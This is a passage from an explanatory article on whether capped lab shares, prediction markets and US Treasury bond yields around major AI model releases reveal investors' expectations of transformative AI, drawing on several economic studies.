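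Prediction markets avoid some of these problems by letting people bet on an event directly. Around the time of the listing, traders on Polymarket gave Anthropic a 44% chance of reaching a $1.75 trillion valuation by the end of 2026, according to The Business Times. A similar contract on a $20 trillion valuation by 2036 would be more useful here, but a small market that locks up money for ten years would attract few informed traders.

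The OpenAI Foundation's warrant is the closest thing to a long-dated option on an AI lab. It pays out only if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold in fifteen years. The warrant doesn't trade, but a market price for it would be much better evidence of buyers' views of extreme outcomes than OpenAI's valuation is.

### What a capped share's price would show

A capped share pays the same in every outcome above its cap, so its price contains no information about how large those outcomes might be. Suppose a cap on all of Anthropic's shares took effect at a company value of $5 trillion. The total price of the capped shares would be

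capped price = p × $5 trillion + (1 − p) × ordinary value

as long as the ordinary value is below $5 trillion and the transformed value is above it. The transformed value has dropped out of the formula. A buyer who expects $50 trillion and one who expects $10 trillion would pay the same amount if they agreed on p and on the ordinary value.

| Ordinary and transformed value | p | Price without a cap | Price with the cap | Difference |
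|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion and $10 trillion | 5.6% | $1.5 trillion | $1.22 trillion | $0.28 trillion |
| $1 trillion and $50 trillion | 1.0% | $1.5 trillion | $1.04 trillion | $0.46 trillion |
| $0.5 trillion and $10 trillion | 10.5% | $1.5 trillion | $0.97 trillion | $0.53 trillion |

The difference is the value of the residual claim, which equals the price of a call option on the whole company with a strike price of $5 trillion. If capped and uncapped shares in the same company both traded, the gap between their prices would measure that value directly, but if only capped shares traded, the residual claim would have no market price.

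A capped price is easier to interpret in one respect, because calculating p doesn't require an estimate of the transformed value. If buyers agree that the ordinary value is $1 trillion, a capped price of $1.22 trillion implies a p of 5.6% whether the transformed value is $10 trillion or $50 trillion. This works only if the cap takes effect well above the ordinary value. If it took effect at $0.5 trillion, investors would receive the same amount in both futures, and we could learn nothing about transformative AI from the price.

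By October 2025, Microsoft's stake in OpenAI was already worth more on paper than its cap. If Microsoft's claim had been traded, its price would have depended mostly on how soon OpenAI could pay and whether OpenAI would survive long enough to do so.

OpenAI has since used a cap in another business. In May 2026 it set up the OpenAI Deployment Company, which installs AI systems for business customers, and kept majority ownership. According to Peterson, Axios reported that outside investors have a minimum return of 17.5% and capped profits. The level of the cap isn't public. OpenAI receives what is left after outside investors are paid, and the price those investors pay mainly reflects how safe they think the minimum return is, not how large the business might become.

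## Do bond markets expect transformative AI?

Long-term interest rates give no clear sign that investors expect transformative AI. If investors were nearly certain of an extreme growth boom or human extinction within a decade, rates would be several times higher. But rates in late 2026 could be consistent with a one-in-four chance or with no chance. Around major AI releases, yields on US government bonds have tended to fall by about a tenth of a percentage point. The simplest theory predicts that yields would rise if the releases made investors expect faster growth.

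### Why expected growth should raise interest rates

Someone who expects to be much richer in twenty years has less reason to save now, and someone who expects AI to kill everybody has almost none. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that either belief, if it became common, would shrink the supply of savings and push up long-term real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. The standard relation is

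r = ρ + g/σ − v/(2σ²)

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the expected growth of consumption per person. The parameter ρ is people's impatience plus the yearly chance of extinction, v is the variance of growth, and σ measures how willing people are to let their spending vary over time.

In Chow and colleagues' example, σ is 1 and ρ is 1%. Growth of 1% a year gives a real rate of 2%, while growth of 30% a year, their threshold for transformative AI, gives 31%. A 1% yearly chance of extinction would add about one point. Uncertainty about growth lowers the rate because people save as a precaution, and a standard deviation of 10 points would lower it by half a point.

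Few investors are certain of 30% growth, so the effect of a small chance of it matters more than the effect of certainty. Suppose growth stays at 1% for ten years and then jumps to 30% with probability p. The table gives the real yield, or annual return after inflation, on a bond that makes a single payment after 30 years.

| Chance of 30% growth from year ten | Real yield on a 30-year bond |
|---|---|
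| 0% | 2.00% |
| 5% | 2.17% |
| 10% | 2.35% |
| 25% | 2.96% |
| 50% | 4.30% |
| 100% | 21.3% |

Replacing the boom with extinction in year ten barely changes yields for any probability up to 50%, because the payment is worth almost nothing to the bond's owner in either case. Bond yields alone therefore can't show whether investors expect a boom or extinction.

The 30-year US Treasury bond yielded 5.23% on November 25, 2026, according to Dow Jones' *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.234%* (2026). If buyers expect inflation of a little over 2% a year, the real yield is about 3%. In the table, that matches a 25% chance of transformative AI if the real rate without AI would be 2%. But if investors also want an extra percentage point for lending to a government with large deficits, the same yield implies no chance of transformative AI.

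Chow and colleagues tested the link between growth and real interest rates using inflation-linked bonds and long-run forecasts from 89 countries. Real rates were higher where forecasters expected faster growth, although no forecast came near 30% growth. In their original 2023 post, they took the low real rates at the time as a sign that investors did not expect transformative AI within ten years, unless the market was wrong.

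That argument is weaker now, because by August 2026 real borrowing costs in major economies were at their highest in more than a decade (Robertson, *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, 2026). Strategists at the Dutch bank ING attribute about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term US yields to AI, mostly through higher growth expectations, but rank inflation and deficits as the leading causes (The News International, *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher*, 2026). AI can also raise yields without raising growth expectations, because AI companies borrow heavily. The Dallas Fed (2026) estimated that their bonds could add about an eighth as much long-term debt to the market in 2026 as the US Treasury does.

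### Yields around 30 model releases

Researchers can study how bond yields change around AI news without knowing the ordinary interest rate. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025, revised July 2026) covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Long-term Treasury yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities and were still lower six weeks after the release. Yields on inflation-protected Treasury bonds also fell. The declines began two or three weeks before the release, possibly because outside testers already had some of the models.

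Bond yields move for many reasons, and thirty events is a small sample. Andrews and Farboodi therefore compared the real results with those from 5,000 sets of random dates, keeping the same number of dates in each year. In another test they kept the release dates and shifted the yield data forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days. They also sorted the releases by whether the median forecast for the arrival of general AI on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, moved earlier or later around each one.

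The table gives the probability of a result at least this extreme if releases and yields were unrelated, corrected for testing many bonds at once.

| Releases | Test | 15 trading days either side | 30 trading days either side |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | random dates | 3.9% | 13.2% |
| All 30 | shifted yields | 8.0% | 15.0% |
| 17 that moved forecasts earlier | random dates | 0.7% | 4.0% |
| 17 that moved forecasts earlier | shifted yields | 3.0% | 12.0% |
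| 13 that moved forecasts later | random dates | 97.6% | 74.4% |

The evidence is fairly good for the shorter window and weak for the longer one. The falls were concentrated around releases that made forecasters expect general AI sooner. That pattern held when any single release was removed, but removing certain pairs or trios made it statistically insignificant.

Yields did not rise around the 13 releases that moved forecasts later. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that these releases were not really bad news. On another Metaculus question, the forecast chance of human-level AI by 2040 rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around these releases, compared with 1.3 around the other 17.

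The first version, *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025), covered releases in 2023 and 2024 and found average falls of more than 0.12 points. It concluded that investors had lowered their growth expectations, their estimate of the chance of extreme outcomes, or both, and that the releases "may have fueled pessimism". The 2026 version keeps that as one interpretation but adds others in which investors expect faster growth. Andrews and Farboodi now say they can't tell from their data which interpretation is right.

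### Why good news about AI might lower yields

Investors may expect lower growth because they think AI will replace workers without making the economy much more productive. In the 2026 paper's simplest model, the average AI release lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year. Across 30 releases, that adds up to 1.47 points, most of a 2% growth rate. It seems unlikely that investors became that pessimistic while the labs kept releasing better models.

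The same fall in yields could mean that each release lowered investors' estimate of the yearly chance of extinction or limitless abundance by 0.098 percentage points, or 2.93 points in total. But either event would make both ordinary and inflation-protected Treasury bonds worthless, so a change in its probability should move both prices by the same proportion. Ordinary bonds gained more at long maturities, so this can't be the whole explanation.

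AI could increase demand for safe assets by making many households poorer or less secure, even as the economy grows richer. In a model by the economist Caleb Maresca, described in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% a year while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. In Caballero's *Speculative-Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (2026), rates fall for a different reason. AI moves income from workers to owners of capital, who save more of it, and their extra savings push down the return that investors require.

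These results depend heavily on the assumptions. In Maresca's earlier model, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), households compete to build up wealth before transformative AI arrives, and one-year interest rates rise to 10–16%.

Faster growth makes government debt safer because it raises tax revenue much more than government spending. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (Kung, Lustig and Paron, 2026) estimates that an extra 0.1 percentage points of yearly productivity growth would add $1.3 trillion, or about 4%, to the value of US government debt. Yields would fall by about 0.7 points if investors fully priced this in. The 0.09-point fall the paper cites around AI releases would then need only about 0.013 points of extra growth per release, or 0.4 points over 30 releases. That is a much more believable change in expectations than a loss of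 1.47 points.

The main weakness of this explanation is that Congress could spend the windfall on tax cuts, as it did in 2001 and 2003. Market data also give it little support, since the cost of insuring against a US government default barely changed around the releases. Lower expected inflation or a smaller premium for holding long bonds could still have helped push yields down, because default insurance doesn't cover either. But lower expected inflation can't explain why inflation-protected yields fell, and corporate bond yields fell too.

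### Open and closed models

How bond yields respond to a new AI model may depend on who can use it. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, studied 47 releases, 24 closed and 23 open-weight, meaning that anyone could download and run the model. Long-term Treasury yields fell by about 0.1 points around the typical closed release and rose by about 0.1 points around the typical open one. Across all 47, the change was close to zero.

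This makes the total size of the falls much less puzzling, since good news of one kind may have offset the other. It also fits the idea that it matters who receives the gains. A closed model leaves most of the profit with its developer and the developer's shareholders, while an open one lets the gains spread through the economy.

But the open-model result is less certain, because in some tests Björkegren could not clearly distinguish the rise from the general trend in yields. Unlike Andrews and Farboodi, he also found no meaningful difference between releases that moved AI forecasts earlier and those that moved them later. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases from Meta and DeepSeek, which mostly publish open-weight models, the pattern they had found remained but was less statistically significant.

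### How high lab valuations fit with falling yields

AI labs can be worth trillions of dollars without investors expecting the whole economy to boom. *What Does the Market Really Think About AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) distinguishes large profits for a few companies from broad gains in living standards.

Under the mid-range assumptions used earlier, the recent valuations of Anthropic and OpenAI would require combined sales of about $2.3 trillion in 2036. If the labs earned all of it by doing work that had previously cost their customers $2.5 trillion, those customers would save $0.2 trillion, or about 0.1% of world output that year. The labs' shareholders would do very well, but the economy would hardly grow faster unless the displaced workers went on to produce something else.

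Falling yields can also raise share prices directly. If shareholders require a 10% annual return and a company's cash grows by 2% a year after the tenth year, a 0.1-percentage-point fall in the required return raises the value of that later cash by about 2%. For a lab worth $1.5 trillion, mostly because of distant profits, that adds roughly $25–30 billion. Investors who value safety more might buy both government bonds and AI shares, using the shares as insurance against losing their jobs, as in Chen's model.

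Neither account requires share prices to jump at each release. The S&P 500 and Nvidia's shares moved about as much around the 30 releases as they did around random dates. Share prices are also harder to interpret than bond yields. Chow and colleagues point out that faster growth raises future profits but also raises the interest rate investors use to discount them, while a higher risk of extinction lowers share prices.

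### Observations that would separate the explanations

Each explanation predicts something besides a fall in Treasury yields.

| Explanation | What else should happen around releases | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Lower expected growth | Long-run growth forecasts fall | Unknown; the S&P 500 barely moved |
| Less fear of extremes | Ordinary and inflation-protected bonds gain equally | Ordinary bonds gained more |
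| Wealthy owners save more | Corporate yields fall too, and closed releases lower yields more than open ones | Both happened |
| Investors avoid risk | The gap between corporate and Treasury yields widens | It didn't widen around releases that moved AI forecasts earlier |
| Better public finances | Default insurance gets cheaper, and Treasury yields fall by more than corporate yields | Neither clearly happened |

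The savings explanation fits best so far, but corporate yields could also have fallen because AI made the borrowers look safer.

Bad news about AI did not raise bond yields in two episodes in autumn 2026, though it might be expected to if good news lowers them. On October 15 the ten-year Treasury yield fell by 0.09 percentage points during an AI scare, despite two high inflation reports (Yardeni, 2026, *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields*). In early November a sell-off in AI shares left long-term yields essentially unchanged. Brooks (2026, *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*) took this as evidence that deficits, not AI, had pushed yields up.

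Single episodes like these are weak evidence, because other news arrives at the same time and investors often buy government bonds when shares fall. Applying Andrews and Farboodi's tests to the models released in 2026 would be more informative. Their sample ends in December 2025, so those releases could not have influenced their choice of method. The 30-year yield rose by 0.4 percentage points between the start of 2026 and late November, so a fall around releases would stand out against the trend.
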